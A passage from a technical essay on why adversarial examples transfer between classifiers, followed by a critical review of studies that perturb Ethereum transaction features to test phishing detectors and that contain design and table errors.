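An attacker who can change only one feature and relies on the surrogate's gradient will change the second. This target is more sensitive to the first, so the attack has only a third of the effect of a direct one. The attack transfers better when the attacker can change both features, because it then depends only on the signs of the gradient, and the surrogate's signs match the target's.

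The cosine can be more misleading when the surrogate's gradient has a wrong sign. If that gradient is (−1, 3) instead, the alignment is zero. The L2 attack then has no effect on the target's loss, but the single-feature attack raises the second feature and still achieves a third of the largest increase its budget allows. The attack on every feature lowers the first and raises the second, which reduces the target's loss by 2ε and makes the correct label more secure. Demontis and colleagues note that the measure of alignment needs adjusting for budgets other than L2.

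On this analysis, two algorithms share a weakness if their gradients point in similar directions at the inputs under attack. For two linear models with two classes, the cosine between their weight vectors measures this alignment for every input. A logistic regression and a linear SVM with similar weights will therefore have nearly the same weaknesses. For nonlinear models, the alignment varies from one input to the next and has to be measured.

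### Why transfer can work in only one direction

Attacks often transfer better in one direction than the other, even though the alignment between two models' gradients is the same in both. One reason is that models differ in how far their loss must rise before they make an error. Suppose model A has the gradient (3, 1) and makes an error once its loss rises by 3, while model B has the gradient (1, 3) and makes an error once its loss rises by 1.5. With an L2 budget of 1, a direct attack on either model raises its loss by 3.16, which is enough to fool it. An attack transferred from the other model raises the loss by 1.90, which is enough to fool B but not A.

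When an attacker can change only one feature, even the relative effect can depend on which model the attack was built on. Suppose that B's gradient is (1, 1.1) instead. An attack built on B changes the second feature and achieves a third of the largest possible effect on A. An attack built on A changes the first feature and achieves 91% of the largest possible effect on B, because B is almost equally sensitive to both features. An attack built on a surrogate that relies heavily on one feature can therefore transfer well to a target that relies on many, even though the reverse attack transfers poorly.

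Transfer also depends on how smooth the surrogate's loss is, because the attacker climbs that loss and not the target's. Demontis and colleagues illustrate this with a complex surrogate whose loss is jagged and a simple one whose loss is smooth. The attack on the jagged loss stops at a minor peak and fails even against the same kind of model trained on different data, while the attack on the smooth loss works against both complex and simple targets. They therefore advise using simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates, which they tested in experiments on digits and malware. Attacks also transfer better when they continue past the surrogate's boundary to the highest loss the budget allows, since the target's boundary may lie a little further on.

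### Models without a useful gradient

The analysis does not work for trees because their gradient is zero almost everywhere. S is then zero, R would require dividing by zero, and the predicted rise in loss is zero even for a perturbation that changes the label. Demontis and colleagues therefore leave random forests out of their direct gradient attacks, and note that an attacker can use either a more complex method or a surrogate with a usable gradient.

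In the earlier example, the phishing transaction has x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.5. Suppose the attacker uses the linear rule 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.2 as the surrogate. The shortest L2 perturbation that fools this rule has a length of just over 0.25, raising x₁ by about 0.14 and lowering x₂ by about 0.21. It also changes the label given by the tree with its threshold at x₁ = 0.25. The forest and the nearest-neighbour rule keep their labels, with the forest losing at most two of its five votes. If the attacker may change only one feature, they change x₂ because it has the larger weight in the linear rule. The tree never tests x₂, so this attack has no effect on it.

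When a model's output has no gradient, the attacker can compare boundaries instead. With one stored example of each class, the nearest-neighbour boundary is a straight line, and the shortest path across it is in the direction (0.7, 0.2). The cosine between this direction and the linear rule's (2, −3) is 0.30. A direct L2 attack on the nearest-neighbour rule needs a perturbation of 0.39. An attack in the linear rule's direction needs 1.28, which is 0.39 divided by the cosine, if the features may take any value. The first-order reasoning therefore still applies when the boundary is flat. A tree's boundary has corners, so the perturbation needed also depends on which face of the box it reaches.

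### Shared directions

A direct attack follows one direction, but an input usually has many directions in which a perturbation will fool the model. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, count them. Suppose that a model makes an error once its loss rises by c, and that a step of length ε along its gradient g would raise the loss by ε‖g‖. Then the largest number of mutually perpendicular perturbations of length ε that each raise the loss by at least c is

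k = (ε‖g‖/c)²,

rounded down, and never more than the number of features. If the direct attack is five times as strong as it needs to be, 25 perpendicular attacks also work. Doubling the budget multiplies the number by four. This helps to explain why transfer becomes easier with larger budgets, since two models with many adversarial directions each are more likely to have some in common.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with perturbations of L2 length up to 5. A perturbation of length 5 is large, equal to changing every pixel by about 0.18. They found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the first network, and 25 of these also fooled the second. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%. Transfer was much rarer between two convolutional networks, which scan an image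 with small filters. An average of 15 directions fooled the first, and only about two of these also fooled the second.

So many directions can transfer only if the two models' boundaries lie close together. The team tested this with logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network, on digits and on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps that includes malware. They measured the distance from each input to each model's boundary in directions that fooled a model, directions towards an example of another class, and random directions. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the nearer one, so a perturbation that goes somewhat past one boundary will usually cross the other. The main exception was when the SVM was the surrogate. The gaps in adversarial directions were then much larger, probably because of how the SVM implementation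 handled ten classes.

In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, adversarial training moved the decision boundary only a little. When the surrogate was an ordinary network, the average distance between its boundary and the target's, measured in the adversarial direction, was 0.32 for another ordinary network and 0.63 for an adversarially trained one. The surrogate's boundary was 1.64 from the input, so a perturbation of about 2.3 would on average reach the trained network's boundary. That is less than half the budget of 5. They conclude that this kind of training had protected the network from direct attacks mainly by gradient masking.

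### Why independent models have similar boundaries

Attacks transfer between models partly because of the data. An accurate linear classifier usually has weights that point at least partly along the line between the average inputs of the two classes, so moving an input towards the other class's average lowers its score for the correct class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that the same perturbation can also fool models that first transform the input, such as quadratic classifiers and neural networks, if two conditions hold. The model's final weights must point sufficiently along the line between the class averages after the transformation, and the transformation must roughly preserve the direction of the perturbation.

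An attacker can compute this perturbation from the data alone, without a surrogate model, and apply it by the same rule to each class. When models had to tell 3s from 7s, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4 reduced a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a quadratic model's from 99.3% to 51%, and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network did not meet the second condition, and its accuracy fell from 99.9% to 76%. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the theorem gives no prediction for such a network. On this account, algorithms share a weakness when they all use the difference between the class averages to predict the label.

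For linear classifiers there is a still more general result. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, take a training set that a linear classifier can separate without error, and the SVM with the widest margin on it. They prove that moving any training example along the SVM's weight vector, towards the other class, will eventually fool every linear classifier that makes no errors on the set. The SVM's weight vector has the form w* = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where no αᵢ is negative and Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0. For another classifier with weights w and offset b,

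w·w* = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b).

The classifier labels every training example correctly, so each yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is positive. The sum is therefore positive, and the two weight vectors are less than 90 degrees apart. Charles and colleagues extend the result to linear classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source. With high probability, these classifiers have a shared direction for most of the training data.

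The guarantee does not limit the length of the perturbation, which may have to be enormous if the cosine is small. It also does not cover every surrogate. Two accurate classifiers can each be within 90 degrees of w* and still be more than 90 degrees from each other. An attack along the weights of one then makes the other more confident in the correct label.

Charles and colleagues also find a shared direction for certain two-layer networks. This direction works on linear classifiers too, but the direction found for linear classifiers does not necessarily work on the networks. They suggest that attacks transfer more easily from complex models to simple ones. This does not necessarily contradict the advice of Demontis and colleagues to use simple surrogates, because the two groups study different questions. Charles and colleagues ask whether a direction exists that works at some distance, while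 Demontis and colleagues ask how well an optimisation within a fixed budget will do on a strongly or weakly regularised version of the same kind of model. Complexity alone therefore does not determine which of two models is the better surrogate.

### A task on which transfer fails

Two models can both be accurate but fragile without sharing adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with the same 3s and 7s by altering two pixels in the centre of each image. In the 3s one of the pixels is positive and the other negative, and in the 7s both have the same sign. Neither pixel alone predicts the digit, so a linear model makes no use of them. A quadratic model can multiply the two, and the sign of the product predicts the label perfectly.

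Both models are accurate on this task, and a small perturbation can fool either. The usual gradient attack fools the linear model, and changing the two central pixels fools the quadratic one. Neither attack transfers, so an attacker must combine the two perturbations to fool both models. On the unaltered images, attacks transferred between the same two kinds of model more than 60% of the time.

The example matters when comparing algorithms because what a model can represent limits what an attacker can exploit. A linear model cannot use a clue that consists of a combination of two features. A tree can represent such a clue by testing one feature and then the other, but ordinary training may miss it because it chooses one test at a time. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset separates models this cleanly.

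They add that such a separation is of limited value to a defender, because an attacker who can send the target enough queries may be able to train a close copy of it. Attacks on the copy will then work on the target, however different the target is from the models that other people train on the same data.

### Predictive but brittle patterns

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes a cause for the resemblance between models. In the paper, a feature is any numerical function of the whole input, such as how furry an animal looks. It is called a pattern here, because a feature in the rest of this discussion is a single input value. A pattern f is useful if it correlates with the label y, which is +1 or −1, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed every input,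 within the budget, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. A useful pattern that is not robust is called brittle.

Suppose a pattern is a weighted sum, f(x) = w·x, and an attacker can move each input by an L2 distance of up to ε. The attacker can then lower y·f(x) by ε‖w‖ on every input. If the average of y·f(x) was ρ before the attack, the pattern is brittle when ε‖w‖ is greater than ρ. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not it is brittle.

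The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues chose a new label for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network output that label, and stored the image with the new label. A picture that anyone would recognise as a dog might now have the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. When they chose the new labels at random, the network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing.

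In a second version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label. A network that learned to classify by the visible content of these images would do badly on the test, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that people cannot see but that are useful for classifying ordinary photographs.

Attacks transfer between separately trained models if the models learn the same brittle patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network architectures on the second version of the dataset, whose images they had perturbed using a network called ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images. Other pairs of algorithms should likewise share a weakness if both can learn a brittle pattern and both gain accuracy from it. The experiment covers only neural networks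 on images, but the idea extends to tables of records. For example, if an address predicts phishing well in past transactions but a fraudster can replace it at will, it would be a brittle pattern for both a forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, shows that not all adversarial examples arise this way. He attacked one CIFAR-10 network while requiring ten others, with the same architecture and training data, to keep giving the correct label. At each step the perturbation moved towards a chosen wrong label for the first network and towards the right label for the other ten. He then tried the results on a newly trained network that had played no part in the attack:

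| Attack | Success on the network under attack | Success on a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's method, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's method, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

These perturbations also failed as training data. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them under the L∞ budget, the new network reached only 2.5% accuracy on correctly labelled photographs, compared with 23.7% for ordinary PGD.

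He also gives an example where the data contain no brittle patterns by any reasonable definition. The images are all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels and some wrong labels. A simple linear rule withstood changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, but a network trained until it memorised the wrong labels was vulnerable to changes of 0.01. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data.

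In a reply published alongside Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that brittle patterns were the only cause. They added that his examples fit their account of transfer, because the perturbations that taught a new network nothing were the ones that did not transfer. This seems right. A model has some weaknesses of its own and shares others with models trained on similar data, and a successful direct attack may have exploited either kind. Similarly, almost half of the perpendicular directions that fooled the first fully connected network did not fool the second.

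Researchers agree less on what brittle patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* treats them as distinct from the patterns people recognise, while *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents evidence that they are usually small parts of those patterns. If they are small parts, a model that learns a recognisable pattern will tend to learn its brittle details too.

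Adversarial training changes which patterns a network relies on, so it should also change which networks share weaknesses. Consistent with this, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that two networks with the same architecture can share few adversarial examples if only one of them is robust, while robust networks with different architectures can share many. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Attacks made on adversarially trained models transferred better than attacks made on ordinary ones. In one comparison, the target models had all been adversarially trained too, so part of the advantage there may come from their resemblance to the models the attacks were made on.

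### How networks store what they learn

Brittle patterns explain why networks might have common weaknesses, but not which perturbation will exploit them. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on limited space inside the network. A layer with m outputs can have only m mutually perpendicular directions. If the network has to represent more than m concepts there, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Evidence for one concept then also counts as evidence for or against others.

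Their simplest network compresses the input x to h = Wₑx and scores each class c by w_c·h. They prove that the perturbation of a given L2 norm that most increases class k's score relative to class j's is proportional to Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j). The attack therefore changes each input feature in proportion to the dot product of that feature's column of Wₑ with w_k − w_j, even if the feature is evidence for an unrelated class.

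Whether an attack transfers can depend on how each network arranges the classes. Suppose, in an invented example, that there are four classes with one input each, and a network places them in two dimensions, at right angles around a circle in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the four inputs in the proportions (−1, 1, 1, −1). A second network uses the order 1, 2, 4, 3, and its best attack is (−1, 1, −1, 1). The inner product of the two attacks is zero, so each attack works on its own network but has no effect on the other network's choice between classes 1 and 2. If both networks had used the same order, the attacks would have been identical.

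According to Stevinson and colleagues, correlations in the data largely determine how a network arranges its features, so networks trained on similar data tend to arrive at similar arrangements. In their synthetic tasks, PGD found perturbations whose cosine similarity with the predicted optimum was at least 0.92 on average, and the rate of transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements became more alike. Attacks on vision transformers trained on real images also had the predicted structure, although the clearest tests involved a deliberately narrow layer. The theory predicts that networks share weaknesses when they compress the same correlated data in the same way. It makes no prediction about trees or nearest neighbours, which have no layer that does this. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability.

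*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows that two networks can have different internal representations and still be equally vulnerable to the same attacks on their input. It considers a network f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the internal representation, and a second network that uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, for some invertible matrix Q. The matrices cancel when the second network computes its output, so both networks give the same output for every input, including any input an attacker has altered.

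An attack that alters the representation directly transfers less well than one that alters the input. If Q is a random rotation, the share of the effect that carries over is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Its average is zero, and its typical size is about √(2/(πH)), which shrinks as the number of dimensions H grows and is 3.5% for 512 dimensions. In an experiment with ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point, perturbations of the images transferred between models, while perturbations of the internal representations mostly did not.

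This result is compatible with the theory of superposition. Rotating the whole circle of four classes changes the representation but not the best attack on the input. Swapping two classes changes how the network responds to inputs, which changes the best attack. Transfer depends on whether two models respond alike to altered inputs, so a defender gains nothing by replacing one architecture with another if the new model computes nearly the same function. Equal accuracy on ordinary data doesn't prove that two models compute nearly the same function. The task with the two central pixels shows that models can agree on every ordinary image and still respond differently to altered ones.

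### What the theories cannot predict

Attacks can transfer at high rates even when models don't share a weakness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* points out that many experiments allow each pixel to change by up to 16/255 and count any wrong label as a success. A perturbation this large may degrade the image enough to lower the accuracy of many models, whether or not their gradients align. Counting only attacks that produce one particular wrong label, as Nakkiran and Gupta and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem.

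The theories also describe averages more reliably than individual cases. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites work by Katzir and Elovici (2021), who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a specific adversarial example would fool an unseen model. Calculating the alignment requires the target's gradient, which the attacker lacks. A spammer who can send thousands of messages may not mind if most fail, but a high average rate of transfer is much less useful to a fraudster whose account would be closed after one failed attempt.

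## Experiments that change one feature by a fixed rule

The arithmetic for a single feature implies that the ranking of classifiers will depend on which feature changes. *Simple Perturbations Subvert Ethereum Phishing Transactions Detection* (2024) and the extended version that Alghuried and colleagues published in April 2025 test this on Ethereum transactions. The results fit the prediction, but both papers contain errors in design and reporting, some of which change what the numbers mean.

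### The data and the rules

The first dataset has 23,472 transactions, of which 15,989 are benign and 7,483 are phishing. Each record gives the transaction's time, block number, sender, receiver, value and extra input data. The second dataset has 71,250 transactions, of which 57,000 are benign, 11,143 are scams, 3,106 are phishing and one is a fake coin offering. It also records gas (the limit on the computation the sender will pay for) and the price per unit of gas.

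The team trained a random forest, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on each dataset, with a stated split of 80% for training and 20% for testing. On the first dataset they applied four kinds of change:

- They added 5, 15 or 30 minutes, one hour or 24 hours to every timestamp.
- They changed every value by 1%, in a "uniform" and a "proportional" version.
- They replaced senders with different addresses.
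- They replaced receivers with other addresses drawn at random from the dataset.

The table gives accuracy before and after each change.

| Change to the first dataset | Random forest | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp, +24 hours | 0.99 → 0.95 | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.94 → 0.83 |
| Value, "uniform" 1% | 0.99 → 0.69 | 0.98 → 0.69 | 0.96 → 0.96 |
| Value, "proportional" 1% | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.96 → 0.96 |
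| All senders replaced | 0.99 → 0.87 | 0.98 → 0.92 | 0.94 → 0.85 |
| All receivers replaced | 0.99 → 0.84 | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.93 |

Nearest neighbours lost the most accuracy when the time changed and the least when the value or the receiver changed. The forest lost more than the tree or nearest neighbours when the sender or receiver changed. Alghuried and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the forest is more resistant than the other two, which is true for timestamps but not for addresses. They also say address changes affected nearest neighbours the most, although replacing every receiver lowered its accuracy by one point and the forest's by 15.

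The rules altered benign transactions as well as phishing ones, which no real attacker could do. This is a modest limitation, because nearly all the added errors were missed phishing transactions. When a rule replaced every sender, for example, the forest still recognised 99% of benign transactions but only 60% of phishing ones.

### Time and addresses

The accuracy of nearest neighbours fell as the time shift grew, from 94.5% on the original data to 93.4% with a shift of five minutes, 90.0% with an hour and 83.4% with a day. With the one-day shift, it detected 62% of phishing, down from 100% on the original data, while the forest still detected 86% and the tree 88%.

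One possible reason is that the experiment changed the timestamp but not the block number. *Phishing in Wonderland* (Alghuried and Mohaisen, 2026), a later study of transactions from the same source, found a correlation of 0.99 between the two. A tree that tests the block number instead of the timestamp will not react to a false timestamp. Nearest neighbours computes distance from every feature, so a false timestamp always enters the calculation. If the classifier measured time in raw seconds, a shift of one day would add 86,400 to a feature that already had a large influence on the distance. The same lack of scaling would explain why the classifier ignored changes in value, provided that the values were in ether, where most transfers are small numbers. The original paper mentions normalisation only as a treatment for outliers, so the scaling explanation remains a guess.

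The team also tried replacing the sender address in only some of the transactions. Changing 5,000 transactions (21% of the total) lowered the forest's accuracy by about three points, changing 10,000 (43%) lowered it by five, and changing all of them lowered it by twelve. The loss is roughly proportional to the number of changes, as expected when the unchanged transactions keep their labels, so the partial replacements add little to the result for the full replacement.

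Surprisingly, the forest lost two to three times as much accuracy as a single tree. Alghuried and colleagues suggest that the tree handles categorical data well, but so should a forest, which consists of such trees. A better explanation may be that a forest chooses its tests from random subsets of the features, and some subsets contain nothing more useful than an address. A single tree can pick the best feature every time, and on these data it hardly needs addresses. Alghuried and Mohaisen trained a tree on block number and time alone and got an accuracy of 0.96, compared with 0.97 when they added the sender and the input data. Choosing features at random normally makes a forest more robust because it relies on more of them, but here it may have made the forest rely on features that the attacker can replace.

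### The 1% change in value

The study's smallest change, a "uniform" 1% change in value, produced the largest contrast between the algorithms. It reduced the number of transactions labelled as phishing from 7,669 to 119 for the forest and from 7,871 to 178 for the tree, but only from 8,280 to 8,279 for nearest neighbours.

*Simple Perturbations Subvert Ethereum Phishing Transactions Detection* defines the uniform change as adding a fixed percentage to each transaction's value, and the proportional change as adding a random percentage of the original value. Read literally, both rules multiply the value by a number close to 1 and leave a value of zero unchanged, so it is hard to see why their effects differ so much. The uniform rule could flip more than 7,500 labels only if nearly all the phishing transactions had values within 1% of a threshold. Random changes of about the same size would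 then push many of them across too, but the forest's count of benign labels rose by only ten under the proportional rule, from 15,803 to 15,813.

The results make more sense if the uniform rule in practice added a fixed amount to every value, as suggested earlier. That would have pushed many zero-value phishing transactions over a single threshold.

Two findings from Alghuried and Mohaisen are compatible with this hypothesis. They report a correlation of −0.01 between value and class. Value therefore has almost no linear relation to phishing, but a decision tree can still separate zeros from everything else. They also report that the creators of the first dataset had duplicated its phishing records, which would make shared values more common. Neither finding proves the hypothesis, and Alghuried and Mohaisen do not test it. They attribute the difference to proportional changes resembling normal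 transaction patterns. Anyone with the data could settle this by counting the zeros in each class and repeating the experiment with the zeros held fixed.

The tree and the forest both fell to 0.69, so Alghuried and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that the tree is more sensitive to abrupt shifts in value.

### Changes that defeat all three classifiers

On the second dataset, some changes left no difference between the classifiers. The first row of this table shows a change to two features, the sender and the receiver, and each of the other rows shows a change to one.

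| Change to the second dataset | Random forest | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both addresses, to new ones | 0.97 → 0.80 | 0.97 → 0.80 | 0.97 → 0.80 |
| Timestamp | 0.99 → 0.80 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| Block number | 0.99 → 0.95 | 0.99 → 0.95 | 0.99 → 0.94 |
| Value | 0.92 → 0.79 | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Gas | 0.92 → 0.90 | 0.91 → 0.84 | 0.92 → 0.89 |
| Gas price | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.89 |

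The accuracy of 0.80 equals the benign share of the test set, which means that the classifiers labelled practically everything benign. Accuracy on unaltered data was 0.97 in the address experiment, 0.99 in the time experiment and about 0.92 in the financial one, which suggests that the team trained a separate model on each group of features. If so, the address models had only two addresses as input. When both are new, a model of any type has no useful information and will tend to output the most common class. The shared failure would then result from the choice of inputs and be only weak evidence about the three algorithms.

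The timestamp result may have a similar cause. The papers don't report the size of this shift, but if it moved every transaction past the latest time in the training data, the tree would send them all to the same side of its time thresholds, and nearest neighbours would match them with the latest stored examples. All three classifiers would then give nearly every transaction the label that was most common at the end of the period. The tree's collapse also contrasts with its small loss on the first dataset. When two features are almost interchangeable, a tree can split on either one, so it may have relied mainly on the block number in one dataset and on the timestamp in the other.

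The contrast between algorithms when value is changed reappears here, which is the best evidence that it was not specific to the first dataset. The forest lost 13 points and the tree 12, while nearest neighbours lost two. They failed in a different way, however. The forest also misclassified 13% of the benign transactions, so it was not simply labelling everything benign. The gas experiment is the only case in either table where voting clearly helped, as the forest lost two points and the tree seven.

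The team also perturbed all the features at once, which did less harm than changing the addresses alone. The forest kept an accuracy of 95.8% and the tree 91.2%. Perturbing all the features should have included the addresses, so the two experiments must have changed the addresses by different amounts or in different ways. The sizes of the losses are therefore not a valid basis for ranking the features by importance.

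### Errors in the design and the tables

The first problem is that the tables count all 23,472 transactions in the first dataset, but an 80–20 split should leave about 4,700 for testing. Either the team tested the classifiers on transactions that included the training data, or 23,472 is the size of a test set taken from a larger dataset.

The figures in Alghuried and Mohaisen support the second explanation. The dataset's creators started with 5,448 phishing records and 79,216 benign ones, then copied phishing records until they had 38,143. That makes 117,359 records, a fifth of which is 23,472 when rounded. Neither paper draws this connection, so it is an inference from the totals. If it is right, there were about seven copies of each phishing record. The chance that all six other copies of a record landed in the same fifth of the data is about 1 in 15,600, so almost every phishing transaction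 in the test set had an identical copy in the training set. This would explain why all three classifiers detected 100% of phishing on the unaltered data in the timestamp experiment.

Both explanations imply that much of the test data was also in the training data. If so, changing a feature makes a test transaction differ from its training copy, and the loss of accuracy partly measures how well each classifier can still match the two. The loss might be larger or smaller for new phishing transactions, and the classifiers might rank differently.

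The tables on value also have their class columns swapped. For the uniform change, the forest's row gives a recall of 0.02 for benign transactions and 1.00 for phishing. But the forest labelled only 119 transactions as phishing when 7,483 were, so the two recall values must be reversed. The corresponding table after retraining confirms the mistake, because it lists 7,483 benign transactions and 15,989 phishing ones. The timestamp table has a different error. Its counts are the same for all five shifts, although the recall and precision in the same rows imply different numbers of phishing labels.

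Accuracy on unaltered data also varies between tables. For the forest, the difference is only rounding, as 98.82% appears as 0.98 in one place and 0.99 in another. The difference is real for nearest neighbours, which starts at 0.94 in the time and address experiments and at 0.96 in the value experiment, so the team must have changed the algorithm's settings, features or data.

A more serious error affects another experiment on the second dataset, in which the rules depended on the class. The team changed the addresses and value of phishing transactions, and the gas and gas price of scams. Alghuried and colleagues report that phishing detection by the forest and the tree fell from about 96% to 1%. But each figure they give as accuracy after the attack is actually the share of the 14,250 test transactions that received a given label. For example, the forest labelled 187 transactions as phishing,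 and 187 divided by 14,250 is 1.31%, the exact figure in the 2024 version. The same calculation reproduces all nine published figures.

The paper also lists how many transactions of each class received a wrong label, which makes it possible to calculate the real detection rates:

| | Random forest | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing detected before | 96.3% | 97.0% | 41.5% |
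| Phishing detected after, as published | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Phishing detected after, from the errors | 29.7% | 25.1% | 36.6% |
| Scams detected before | 99.5% | 98.7% | 67.1% |
| Scams detected after, as published | 14.3% | 14.2% | 7.6% |
| Scams detected after, from the errors | 87.5% | 85.3% | 43.8% |

The corrected figures reverse part of the conclusion. On phishing, nearest neighbours lost only five points and ended with a higher score than the random forest, which lost 67. On scams, the random forest and the decision tree lost 12 to 13 points, and nearest neighbours lost 23. In the published version, all three classifiers fail almost completely on both.

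The last problem is the team's use of FGSM, the gradient-sign attack, on value, gas, gas price and timestamp. The team reported that perturbing benign transactions reduced the tree's accuracy to under 10% but left the forest at 94.6% and nearest neighbours at 80.2%. None of these classifiers has a useful gradient, yet both papers give the standard formula without naming a surrogate model or the size of the perturbation, so it isn't clear what attack the classifiers faced. The large gap between tree and forest might be due to the algorithms themselves or to the unknown surrogate. Some results are also uncertain, since the 2024 version gives the tree's recall for phishing under attack as 0.75% and the 2025 version gives it as 0.75.

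### Retraining on the same changes

Alghuried and colleagues then retrained each classifier on a mixture of original and altered transactions, a form of adversarial training. After the uniform change in value, accuracy returned to 0.99 for the forest and 0.98 for the tree. When timestamps were a day late, both scored 0.98, and nearest neighbours recovered from 0.83 to 0.94. They also report accuracies of 0.98 to 0.99 against the class-specific attacks on the second dataset, although nearest neighbours still mistook 8.4% of phishing transactions for benign ones in one test and 9.7% in another.

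They describe adversarial training as highly effective, but they tested whether a classifier can learn a change after seeing examples of that same change. Suppose that a feature is zero for phishing transactions and that the attack adds 0.01 to each. The retraining data then contain phishing at 0 and at 0.01, and a decision tree can learn a narrow range around each value. If an attacker adds 0.02 instead, the transactions will fall outside both ranges. Nearest neighbours has even less to learn, since it can store the shifted transactions and find them again during the test.

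Overlap between the training and test data would make the recovery even easier. If the training set contains copies of a phishing transaction in the test set, altering those copies by the same rule produces the altered test transaction exactly or nearly, so the retrained classifier only has to recognise it.

A test of robustness would alter the test transactions by a rule that the classifiers had not been trained on. For example, the team could have trained on one-hour delays and tested on two-day delays, or trained on increases in value and tested on decreases. An attacker who knew about the retraining would look for such gaps. In Kantchelian and colleagues' experiments, training boosted trees against changes to a few pixels made them easier to fool with changes measured in other ways.

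Replacing addresses at random is different because no training set can include every new address. Training on a set full of random addresses would instead make a classifier ignore addresses, which would protect it against new senders but lose any real information that addresses hold. On the first dataset, however, the team retrained only for changes in time and value, not for the address changes, which had reduced the forest's accuracy more than that of the other two classifiers.

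### What the 2026 study adds

Alghuried and Mohaisen reused the first data source with a better procedure. They divided the records into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeated this for each part, and averaged the results. They also defined what an attacker on Ethereum can do, which includes choosing when to send a transaction and creating new addresses but not rewriting confirmed blocks. They tested altered features on a decision tree and nearest neighbours, but not on a random forest.

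The later study changed the time feature by shuffling timestamps among transactions or spreading them evenly over 2017 and 2018. Nearest neighbours was again more fragile than the tree. Its accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.78 and its phishing detection from 95% to 50%, while the tree's accuracy only fell from 0.97 to 0.95. This is the only earlier ranking that the study clearly repeats, and it does so under a much harsher rule than a one-day delay.

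The tree's strong result again depended on the block number staying unchanged. The study rates block numbers as resilient because nobody can alter them once the network has confirmed a block. But a fraudster can still change both features by delaying a transaction.

The study replaced each transaction's sender address with one computed from the old address, a secret value and the transaction's position in the data. The tree fell from 0.97 to 0.92, and nearest neighbours from 0.95 to 0.94. This reversed the ranking from the 2025 experiment, in which nearest neighbours lost nine points and the tree six. The two experiments used different features and different replacement addresses, and either difference could explain the reversal.

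The results for value and for the input data are unusable. The two rows are identical in every figure, for both classifiers, though the changes and the starting models were different. For nearest neighbours, both rows report an accuracy of 0.94, a precision of 0.62 (the share of its phishing labels that were correct) and a phishing recall of 0.32, which is possible only if about 7% of the transactions are phishing. In the oversampled data about a third are, which would put the accuracy near 0.72. The 7% is close to the 6.4% in the records before duplication, so the rows may come from a different version of the data than the baseline beside them. For the tree, the published F1 score doesn't match the published precision and recall, from which it should be calculated. The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the 2025 result on value.

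The paper's criticism of the data is more important. When Alghuried and Mohaisen repeated the dataset creators' method without the duplicated phishing records, the F1 score fell by about 18%. They argue that balancing a dataset with duplicates makes detectors look better than they would be in use. Yet the results of their own tests with altered times and senders are consistent with a phishing share of about one third, which suggests that those tests still included the duplicates. On a second collection, in which phishing made up only 0.15% to 0.34% of accounts, a decision tree found between 9% and 16% of the phishing accounts with no features altered. Such a detector's failure on ordinary data would matter more than a ten-point loss from an altered timestamp.

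### The ranking in intrusion detection

Network intrusion detectors also classify tables of records, one for each connection, so they offer a comparison from outside finance. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained a random forest, boosted trees and two neural networks to separate attack traffic from benign traffic. Among several attacks, Zaro included a control that moves each of 42 features up or down by the same amount, choosing the direction at random. Like the Ethereum experiments, the control doesn't use the model to choose its changes, but it changes 42 features at once instead of one.

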